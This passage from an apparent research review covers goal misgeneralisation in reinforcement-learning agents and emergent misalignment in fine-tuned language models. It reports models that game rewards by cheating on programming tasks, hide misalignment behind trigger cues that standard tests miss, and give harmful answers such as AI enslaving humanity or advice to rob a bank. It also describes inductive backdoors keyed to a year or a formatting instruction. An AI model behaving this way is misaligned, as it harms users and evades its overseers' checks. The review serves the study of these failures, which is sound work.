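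They then prove a lemma about any training method that could produce any agent whose policies are optimal for *U* on all the training distributions. If training is ambiguous between *U* and a substantially divergent *V*, the method may produce an agent that undergoes goal misgeneralisation. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for *V* under every possible distribution. The method may produce this agent because *U* and *V* have the same optimal policies in training, so the agent's policies are optimal for *U* there too. Under the distribution where the goals diverge, the agent still does as well as possible on *V* but very badly on *U*.

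In CoinRun, *U* could be the goal of reaching the coin as quickly as possible, and *V* the goal of reaching the end of the level as quickly as possible. The same policies are best for both while the coin is at the end. When the coin is off the quickest route to the end, every policy that is best for *V* misses it.

The lemma doesn't establish how likely this outcome is. It assumes only that the training method can produce any of the optimal agents, and a method that produced the end-seeking agent once in a million runs would meet that assumption. Real training algorithms are more likely to produce some policies than others, which the lemma doesn't account for. It therefore supports the claim that good results in training don't guarantee that an agent has learned the intended goal, but not a prediction that a particular agent will fail.

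Goal misgeneralisation can also occur when the intended goal and the proxy have different optimal policies in training. In keys and chests, for example, an agent that collected keys but never opened a chest would earn no reward in training. The maze agent kept using location even after the researchers began to vary the position of the cheese. Training often stops at a policy that is good enough, and a policy built on a proxy can be good enough without being optimal.

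Langosco and colleagues consider two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralisation: the training environment must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not later. Most complex tasks meet both conditions, but the conditions are not sufficient. The existing demonstrations are little help in estimating the risk because researchers deliberately designed many of them to show the failure, as Shah and colleagues say of their own examples. They suggest varying the features that stayed fixed in training and measuring how many of these changes lead the agent to pursue the wrong goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has since studied which goals agents learn in mazes.

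### Goals or habits

Some evidence suggests that "goal" is too strong a word for what these agents learned. The CoinRun agent might just have a habit of moving right and jumping over whatever is in the way. Its network had two parts, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated the reward still to come. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest at the end of a level, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. They then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The two parts therefore didn't share a single goal, since the critic's estimates fit reaching the wall but the actor's behaviour fit moving right.

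In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside a network trained to solve cheese mazes. They found that eleven of its channels (groups of internal units) tracked the location of the cheese. They concluded that the network had several goals and that the context determined which one it pursued. On this evidence, "go to the corner" would at best summarise what such a network usually does.

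Shah and colleagues can reply that their definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything. To guard against trivial descriptions, they look for a substantial task that the model does nearly optimally in the new setting. This reply is reasonable, since attributing a goal to an agent is useful when it predicts what the agent will do in untested cases. In CoinRun, the goal and the habit lead to nearly the same predictions. The agent's behaviour in the maze is better evidence of a goal, because the route to the corner differs from maze to maze and may lead away from the corner for a while. An agent that moved up and right out of habit would often get stuck in a dead end.

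Mini and colleagues' results also give some support to describing the network as having goals. They could redirect the network by changing a single activation, one number inside it, which suggests that parts of the network work as a target. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses "internally-represented goals" broadly enough to cover learned representations that play this role, even in agents that don't plan with an explicit model of reward.

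### The objection to "misgeneralisation"

The AI alignment researcher Nate Soares objects to the word "misgeneralisation". In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, he argues that it covers two different ways for an AI trained to make people happy to go wrong. The AI might pursue a concept of happiness that matches ours in ordinary cases but also covers people kept in cells and drugged with opiates. Or it might never have pursued happiness, and instead have had a mixture of other drives that happened to make people happy during training. Soares thinks the term is misleading in both cases, but more so in the second. He draws an analogy with evolution, which selected primates for leaving descendants. The primates that invented condoms had never been pursuing a concept of reproductive fitness, so they were not extending that concept wrongly.

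Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that "generalisation" can describe how a system acts in situations other than those it was trained in, whether or not the AI generalises in its own reasoning. He said that "mis" compares this behaviour with what the programmer intended, as when programmers say that their software did the wrong thing. Another commenter answered that "misgeneralisation" still suggests one naturally correct way to generalise, and proposed "malgeneralization", while conceding that people might take this to mean malice.

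Byrnes's reading seems the better one, as long as we remember that the agent is wrong only relative to the goal its trainers had in mind. An agent that runs to the end of every level extends its own rule consistently, just as someone who projects "grue" does. One of the researchers behind the CoinRun experiments said in the discussion that their own definition was flawed, partly because it is doubtful how to extend a reward function beyond the situations it was used in, but knew of no definition without similarly serious flaws.

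Soares's distinction is worth keeping, whatever it is called, because it affects what trainers should do. If an AI has the wrong concept of happiness, they need to correct the concept in unusual cases. If it has a mixture of drives, they first need to get it to pursue one particular concept. The keys-and-chests agent looks more like the mixture, since it pursued both objects in a balance that suited the training levels.

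He also worries that treating the two problems as one makes it easier to dismiss both. He has often met people who think that having the wrong concept of happiness is a lack of skill, which smarter systems won't have. A more capable AI will probably understand what people mean by happiness, but it may still not act on it. The network that Mini and colleagues studied tracked the cheese, but reaching the cheese was only one of the goals it pursued.

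## Predicting an agent's goal from its training history

When a reward fits two goals equally well, the learner's inductive bias determines which one the agent pursues. If researchers could measure that bias in trained agents, they might be able to predict a new agent's goal before training it. Jason Brown and Edward Young attempt this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* for agents trained on one task or on two in a row.

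### Agents with one or two training goals

Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object in 8-by-8 mazes, with a new maze for every attempt. The object was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring. An agent saw the maze as an image, gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for every other step. Each training stage lasted 3 million steps and kept the same object as the goal. In the first stage, one agent trained on each of the 12 objects. Copies of each agent then trained for a second stage, each with one of the eight red or black objects as its goal, which gave 96 more agents and 108 in all. For a later analysis, Brown and Young expanded the set to 298 agents by also training in mazes that contained a distractor, an object with no effect on the reward.

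The researchers then tested every agent in mazes with two objects. The test objects included a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a solid circle and a hollow diamond. Four colours and six shapes give 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent attempted 100 mazes per pair, and they recorded which object it reached first, or neither if it reached none within 200 steps.

An agent could choose inconsistently in such tests, for example by preferring crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. To test for this, Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, like a chess rating. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each of the others. Excluding near-ties, 89.7 per cent of these predictions were correct. The agents' preferences were therefore largely consistent, although nothing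 in their training required this. An agent that simply moved towards whatever looked most like a cross would also be consistent.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. For example, an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence of all the features and black had the weakest, which makes sense because the maze walls were black too.

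Goals from the first stage persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds far more than an agent trained only on the red cross. Early goals could also hinder later ones. An agent trained on another red object and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it never valued crosses nearly as much as an agent that started with the red cross. In some of these cases, performance did not drop when the goal changed, because the agent was already heading for things that shared a feature with the new goal.

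### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young explain these results with a small model, which they call latent policy gradients. It describes each object by a list *x* of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the others. A second list of ten numbers, the weights *w*, stands in for the 4.8 million parameters of the agent's network. The saliency matrix *S*, a ten-by-ten table of numbers, converts the weights into a value for each feature. The value of an object is

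*v*(*x*) = *x*·*Sw*,

which is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. In a maze with objects *a* and *b*, the model predicts that the agent will reach *a* first with probability

*P*(*a*) = e^(*v*(*a*)) / (e^(*v*(*a*)) + e^(*v*(*b*)) + 1).

The 1 in the denominator represents reaching neither object.

The model then simulates training. Suppose the goal *g* is the only object in the maze, and let *P* be the probability that the agent reaches it. The simulation changes *w* in small steps that increase *P* + *τh*(*P*). The function *h* is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest when *P* is one half, so the second term stops *P* from getting too close to 1. The number *τ* sets how strong this effect is. The slope of the whole expression with respect to *w* is

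(1 − *τv*(*g*)) · *P*(1 − *P*) · *Sᵀg*,

where *Sᵀ* is *S* with its rows and columns swapped. The first two factors are single numbers and only *Sᵀg* is a list, so every step changes the weights along the same direction, *Sᵀg*. The steps stop when *v*(*g*) reaches 1/*τ*. We will call this the trained value, *V*.

We can now work out what training on *g* does to the value of any other object. If the weights start at zero, they end at *αSᵀg* for some number *α*. The goal's value is then *α*(*g*·*SSᵀg*). This has to equal *V*, so *α* is *V*/(*g*·*SSᵀg*). For another object *x*, the value is therefore

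*v*(*x*) = *V* · (*x*·*SSᵀg*) / (*g*·*SSᵀg*).

For a given goal, the value of *x* is proportional to *x*·*SSᵀg*, so the matrix *SSᵀ* measures similarity between objects. It plays the same role in this ten-weight model as the kernel *K* does in a full network, but Brown and Young estimate it from the agents' behaviour, without looking at the network's parameters.

In an invented example, *S* has 2 on its diagonal for every shape, 1 for every colour, and 0 everywhere else. The diagonal of *SSᵀ* then has 4 for shapes and 1 for colours. After training on a red cross, *g*·*SSᵀg* is 4 + 1 = 5. A black cross shares only the shape, so it gets 4/5 of the trained value, and a red ring shares only the colour, so it gets 1/5. If the trained value is 5, the black cross is worth 4 and the red ring 1. Ignoring mazes where the agent reaches neither, it chooses the black cross with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³),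 or about 95 per cent.

### Training in stages as successive projection

A second stage of training follows the same rule but starts from the weights the first stage produced. The weights that give the new goal a value of *V* form a flat surface in the ten-dimensional space of possible weights. Training projects the weights onto that surface, meaning it moves them to the nearest point. This is the smallest change that achieves the new value, so much of what the first stage taught remains.

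The table continues the invented example, with a trained value of 5 at the end of each stage.

| Training | Value of cross | Value of ring | Value of red | Value of black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3.2 | 4 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black ring | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

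In the third row, the agent starts the second stage already valuing the red ring at 1 because it is red. The value has to rise by only 4, and a fifth of that rise goes to red, so rings end at 3.2, compared with 4 for an agent trained only on the red ring. The value of crosses doesn't change, because no cross appears in the second stage. The agent ends up valuing the red cross at 5.8 and the red ring at 5, so it would still choose its old goal over its current one about 69 per cent of the time.

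Reversing the order in the fourth row also reverses the result. In the last row, the two goals share no feature, and the order makes no difference. In their experiments, Brown and Young likewise saw strong effects of order only when the two goals shared a feature.

The model resembles one that the psychologist Robert Rescorla helped develop in 1972 of how animals learn by association. Suppose an animal has learned that a tone predicts food. If a light later comes on with the tone, the animal will learn little about the light, because the tone already predicts the food. Psychologists call this blocking. In the maze experiments, the colour red blocked learning about the shape of the second goal in much the same way.

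### The estimated similarity measure

*S*, *τ* and the starting weight come to 57 numbers in total, and Brown and Young fitted them once to the choices of all 298 agents. The diagonal entries of the fitted *SSᵀ* show how strongly each feature drives generalisation. For the features that appeared in training goals, they are:

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus sign | 6.1 |
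| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Diamonds rank below both blue and red, which is consistent with the agent trained on a red diamond learning to seek red things. The fitted starting weight is slightly negative, so agents begin with a mild tendency to reach nothing. The fitted formulas predict that an agent trained on a red cross will choose a black cross over a red ring about 89 per cent of the time, excluding mazes where it reaches neither.

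Off-diagonal entries show how training on one feature affects the value of another. Training on solid diamonds raises the value of solid circles (1.28) but barely affects hollow diamonds (−0.003), which gain more from training on rings (0.73). The network apparently grouped these small shapes by whether they were filled in, while most people would probably group the two diamonds together. An engineer who assumed the agent judged similarity as people do would have made the wrong prediction.

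### How it compares with simpler models

Brown and Young compared their model with several alternatives. They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly. The first column of figures gives the error on training histories left out of the fitting. The second gives the error on two-stage agents for models fitted only to one-stage agents.

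| Model | Left-out histories | Two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Order-blind (ignores which stage came first) | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Adds values for pairs of features, but training on one feature can't directly affect another | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| Diagonal *S* only | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probabilities for all outcomes | 0.368 | 0.378 |

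The model that ignores the first stage does much worse than the full model, which is strong evidence that early training matters. The evidence that the order of training matters is weaker. On left-out histories, the order-blind model came within 0.002 of the full model, less than the standard error of either figure. When fitted to all the data, the full model identified the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of the clear-cut pairs and the order-blind model in 87.1 per cent. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but explain little of the overall variation, and that their model may not describe them fully. The successive projections gave a clearer advantage in the second column, where the models were fitted only to one-stage agents, which provide no examples of order.

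The assumption that an object's value is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value also reduces accuracy. Brown and Young calculated the lowest possible error when values are fitted directly to each agent's choices. It is 0.092 if every object has its own value, and 0.125 if values must add up across features. The full model's error on the same data is 0.151, so the assumption accounts for more than half of the gap between the model and the lowest possible error. Some agents seem to have learned to value particular combinations, such as red crosses, in a way that no sum of separate colour and shape values can capture.

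### Shape, colour and the random seed

Shape probably doesn't outweigh colour in general. The maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained image classifiers on simple drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on drawings where these cues disagreed. Three very different kinds of network relied overwhelmingly on colour, and the order of preference among the cues hardly changed over ten random starting points. Scimeca and colleagues attribute this to colour being a simpler cue, because far more settings of a network's parameters compute a simple cue than a complicated one.

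Brown and Young cite Feinman and Lake (2018), *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, as agreeing with their result. The agreement is limited, because Feinman and Lake's labels taught their networks which feature to use, whereas the reward in Brown and Young's mazes favoured neither shape nor colour. Feinman and Lake showed a network a new object and three others, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture, and checked which the network represented as most similar to it. Before training, their image network picked the shape match 38 per cent of the time and the colour match 42 per cent. After it had learned eight categories defined by shape, from six examples each, it picked the shape match 75 per cent of the time. Training on categories defined by colour gave it a colour bias instead, and took less data.

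The result can also depend on the test. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) re-examined image networks' reliance on texture, using images and a procedure closer to those psychologists use with children, and found a preference for shape instead. The strengths that Brown and Young estimated are therefore best read as applying to one kind of network tested on one set of images.

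Another concern is that they trained each agent with only one random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting parameters and other chance events in training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the yellow-line maze. They first found that shrinking the image to the agent's resolution in the original experiment had made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time, so the preference for the gem was weaker evidence than it seemed. After they corrected this, most of the first 100 agents still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference.

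When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. A digital image stores the brightness of red, green and blue separately, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. They think that some agents had learned to find the yellow line by its red component and others by its green one. If so, an agent that chose the green line could appear to be following shape when it was really following colour. Agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, which supports this explanation because agents that ignored the red component would make both choices. This relationship accounted for 56 per cent of the variation on black backgrounds, so other factors must also have affected the agents' choices. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, some had preferences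 that none of the others shared.

These agents had the same training apart from the seed, which also set the levels they saw. A method that knows only the sequence of goals could at best predict how often each preference occurs. The seed probably matters less in Brown and Young's mazes, where red, green and blue each occupied a single component of the image. If it had mattered much there, their model could not have predicted left-out histories as well as it did. But they can't tell how much of the remaining error is due to chance, and averaging over many histories would hide a rare agent with an unusual goal. They also used only one kind of network, one training algorithm and at most two stages, and nobody seems to have published a replication yet.

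### Attempts with language models

Developers train language models in several stages, and early training may have similar effects on them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal space that correspond to character traits. It found that vectors from early in pretraining, the first and longest stage, could still steer the model's behaviour after all the later stages. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (October 2026) found that useful early data can make a model substantially worse at fitting later data if the model is small relative to what it has to learn. This resembles the way early goals hinder later ones. Neither result concerns goals in the sense used for the maze agents, so both are suggestive at most.

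In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how fine-tuning would change a language model. They ran the training examples through the unchanged model and averaged its internal states. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's states while it answered questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" In one test, they used training sets that shifted a model's favourites even though the examples seemed unrelated to them. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each favourite.

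| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The predicted direction of change was right in three cases out of four, but the predicted size was far too small for Reagan, and the prediction for New York City was badly wrong. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, which someone who didn't yet know the outcome might not have been able to pick. Their method has the advantage of taking only about a tenth to a quarter of the computing time of the fine-tuning it was meant to predict. Brown and Young's method needs a large collection of trained agents before it can predict anything, which is practical in small mazes but not for a large language model.

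## How fine-tuned language models extend what they were taught

A large language model already has many concepts when its developers fine-tune it. A few thousand new examples of one kind are consistent with many of these concepts, and only the model's answers on other subjects show which one it has extended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned on one kind of computer code extended what it had learned to questions on almost any subject.

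### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming, each paired with a reply containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese press release about the version published in *Nature*. On a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it replied that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues mention that experts surveyed before publication had not expected anything like it.

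The 6,000 examples fit the rule "write insecure code", but they also fit "harm people who ask for help" and "behave like a malicious character". A model following any of these rules would give the same replies to the training requests. Only the last two rules also apply when a user is bored or short of money.

Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One learned from secure replies to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure replies, but the users had explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned in the standard tests, so the insecure code alone can't explain the result. They suggested that a well-meaning assistant could have written the replies in the teaching examples, whereas the original examples are easier to explain by malice.

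The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and each of the eight datasets made it broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The bad advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code did, which the researchers attributed to how they had generated the data.

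Nearly all of these examples came from language models that researchers had instructed to answer badly. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The high rates of misalignment from model-written data are therefore a poor guide to how often it would arise by accident.

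### Old bird names and the year 1984

*Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) showed that harmless examples can also have surprisingly wide effects. A model trained to use outdated names for birds went on to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The examples fit both the rule "use old names for birds" and the wider rule "answer as someone in the nineteenth century would". The wider rule may be the more natural one for a language model, even if it seems far-fetched to a person, because the model has seen such names mostly in old books, alongside other writing from the time.

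In another experiment, they trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they gave this model a prompt set in 1984, the year in which the first film is set, it adopted the goals of that film's murderous robot.

This is probably about as close to grue as a real result will get. "Benevolent" and "benevolent unless the year is 1984" fit the training examples equally well, and the model extended the second. Grue seems contrived because nothing people know about emeralds connects their colour with a date. The model's pretraining text presumably described both films, so the exception matched a story it had already learned. The fine-tuning examples alone gave no reason to test 1984.

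A model's behaviour can also come to depend on the format of a request. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a large set of ordinary examples and a much smaller set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The questions in the smaller set all included an unusual formatting instruction. The model behaved normally without this instruction, but with it the model often claimed to be Hitler and became broadly misaligned.

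### When a clean test only shows that the context was missing

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways a developer might try to train away emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples in with the bad ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and adding to the training prompts an instruction that explained the bad behaviour. All three worked well on the usual test questions, but some of the misalignment came back when the researchers changed the questions to resemble the training examples. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, and includes the earlier control in which users asked for insecure code for teaching.

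| Model and training | Cue added to the test | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% normal recipes without fish | A fishing trip in place of a road trip | 0 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversation | Answer in a Python template | Under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Answer in a Python template | Under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations | Answer in a Python template | Near 0 | 0.41 |
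| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | A note about preparing a class | Near 0 | 7.1 |

The cue brings back misalignment on many subjects, including some unrelated to the training data. The question about the fishing trip, for instance, has nothing to do with cooking. The last row also weakens the earlier conclusion that a harmless purpose prevents the problem, although GPT-4o with the same training gave misaligned answers only 0.3 per cent of the time with the cue. Training on ordinary conversations afterwards worked much better than mixing them in. It left a rate of 0.41 per cent with the cue, which is very low but still about ten times the rate without it.

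Dubiński and colleagues think fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts. A small invented model shows how this could produce their results. Let the tendency to give harmful answers be *u* in ordinary conversation and *u* + *sc* in a coding context. Training adjusts the weights *u* and *c*, and *s* is how strongly the model registers that the context is coding. Suppose both weights start at zero and we train the model on bad code until its tendency in coding contexts is 1. Each step changes *u* and *c* in the ratio 1 to *s*, so the weights end at

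*u* = 1/(1 + *s*²) and *c* = *s*/(1 + *s*²).

If *s* is 0.5, the tendency in ordinary conversation rises to 0.8, although no training example came from ordinary conversation. If *s* is 2, it rises only to 0.2. Adding harmless conversations to the training data requires a tendency of 0 outside coding, so the only solution is *u* = 0 and *c* = 1/*s*. The model then passes every test in ordinary conversation, but its tendency in coding contexts is still 1. The harmless examples removed the general tendency, but they contained no code, so they couldn't correct the model's behaviour in coding contexts.

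The third method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, and leaves it out when the model is in use. Without inoculation, models trained on the Hitler examples claimed to be Hitler in 31 per cent of tests that included the formatting instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten inoculated models, and seven of them did so in at most 1 per cent of tests. When they put the training instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent in the nine models where inoculation had worked. Some instructions with the opposite meaning also brought the behaviour back. The results varied widely with the random seed, and a second inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers, so these figures show what can happen rather than a typical rate.

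Inoculation seems to work better in conditions closer to those at AI companies. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in their reinforcement learning, in tests without the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found two likely reasons. The first is training a model on its own replies. When tested with the exact training instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time after training on its own replies and 21.6 per cent after training on another model's. The second is training on replies that include written reasoning, which cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent.

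An evaluator who doesn't know what was wrong with the training data is unlikely to think of the right cue. The forum post *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* describes a related problem for research. When a method adds text to the training prompts, the test prompts resemble them less, and that difference alone may explain a lower rate of bad behaviour.

The context can also be a kind of task. Anthropic's researchers studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks to gain reward. Further safety training on chat-like prompts removed the measurable misalignment in chat, but up to 70 per cent of the misalignment remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. The cheating shows that the reward was faulty, because training rewarded it, so it is not straightforwardly goal misgeneralisation. Other harmful actions in new tasks fit the definition better,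 but only if the model was competently pursuing some goal, which a count of harmful actions can't establish.

### Why a broad rule might be easier to learn

In the invented model, the broad rule takes a smaller change to learn when the sense of context is weak. With *s* at 0.5, a model can fit the bad code by raising *u* from 0 to 1, but if it changes only *c*, it has to raise it to 2. In 2026, Anna Soligo and colleagues found something similar in real models. They were able to train narrowly misaligned models, but the general solution was more efficient, meaning roughly that a change of the same size gave a better fit. It was also more stable under small disturbances to the model. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* summarises the result as the general solution consistently achieving lower loss, or training error, on the narrow data.

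Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate rose and fell while they trained one model on risky financial advice. Whenever one version was clearly better aligned than another, it fitted the training data less well. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the fit improved. The search was small and covered only one part of the training procedure, so another method could well find a narrow solution.

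Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o to find out why the broad rule is easy to learn. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state down into features, each corresponding to a direction in the model's internal space. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that fine-tuning on bad examples had strengthened most, and then the ten of those with the most effect on misalignment. They called the strongest of the ten the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original model's internal states made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' states suppressed their misalignment. The second result is more informative because it suggests that the fine-tuned models were relying on that direction.

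Reinforcement learning also supports this account. Bad replies written by another model contain many details, perhaps enough to pass on a whole character to a model trained on them. Wang and colleagues therefore trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reward instead, giving wrong answers a higher score. The model received only a single number for each reply, yet it became misaligned in several fields. Some of the trained models mentioned a "bad boy persona" or something similar in their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

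Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They also searched a million web documents of the kind used in pretraining for text related to these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. On this account, the model learned from fiction and other human writing that someone who does one sort of harm often does others, so fine-tuning it on a narrow set of bad examples is enough to make it behave like such a person in other ways too.

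Misalignment also seems to spread further from tasks the model had learned well while it was still aligned than from tasks it did less well. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal* (2026) found this in experiments on artificial data, but compared only six tasks.

### Similarity, roles and forgetting

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a fine-tuned model extends bad behaviour to prompts that resemble its training data, rather than taking on a general evil character. They ran 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations through the original models and measured how far each prompt's internal representation lay from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to that average drew the most harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across twelve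 combinations of model and training set, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

That correlation probably overstates how well one could predict the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best result, although many other layers also showed the effect. Adding a few random tokens (words or parts of words) to a question could also change the answers a lot, and distance did not predict these changes. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's own harm scores predicted them better.

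They have stronger evidence against a single shared direction. For each fine-tuned model, they extracted the internal direction that best separated misaligned answers from aligned ones, then compared these directions. A similarity of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. In one model, Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from training on bad medical and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical direction from the model trained on bad medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, whereas removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3 per cent.

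The format of the training data also made a large difference. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as programming tasks and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The advice format generally produced more misalignment, and changing the format reduced the rate by 52.5 per cent on average. The usual test questions are conversational, so they resemble requests for advice more than requests for code.

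These results refute the claim that every bad training set moves a model in the same internal direction, though they don't rule out explanations based on characters. Similarity may explain where the misalignment appears, but not why a model trained on insecure code recommends crime instead of just becoming careless. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", characters that appear only in certain contexts, which would fit both sets of findings. Owain Evans, who worked on both the original study and *Conditional misalignment*, adds in an interview summarised by Qureshi that when a model cheats to gain reward, it may have a drive to maximise reward that is not fully integrated into the assistant's character.

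A forum post, *emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, proposes that the model infers from the examples what role it is meant to play. If so, more blatant violations should produce more misalignment. Wang and colleagues found instead that subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This is an imperfect test of the proposal, because the obviously wrong advice led to more absurd or satirical answers, which the researchers graded as incoherent.

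Fine-tuning may cause broad misalignment partly by wearing away a model's earlier safety training, but that can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this effect when they fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. Even the highest-rated answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the lowest-rated ones. However, fine-tuning on secure code caused almost no misalignment, and Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on bad advice affected a version of GPT-4o without safety training about as much as the ordinary version.

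### How robust the findings are

Several groups have reproduced the basic effect, but some claims built on it have held up less well. Wang and colleagues reported that about 200 harmless examples were enough to make a misaligned model behave well again. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first saw a 14-billion-parameter model recover even faster, after only 40 examples of sound financial advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They also found that a sudden turn in the model's parameters, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, didn't consistently coincide with any change in behaviour.

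Rao and colleagues showed how easily a difference in length can be mistaken for a change in values, but they tested only one model, so their result doesn't show that GPT-4o's recovery was an illusion. They also saw no strong effect on a standard test of whether a model will help with harmful requests. The misalignment appeared mainly in harmful answers to innocent questions, so a developer who checked only for refusals could miss it.

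The outcome also depends on the model's state before fine-tuning. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes the effect of the same insecure-code training on copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some copies became more misaligned, others became slightly safer, and the direction of the change switched repeatedly as pretraining went on. The paper's tentative explanation is that the internal representations behind such generalisation can suddenly break down or recover. A forecast based only on the fine-tuning examples would be the same for every copy, so it would be wrong about some of them.

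## Whether a model's representation of truth holds in new settings

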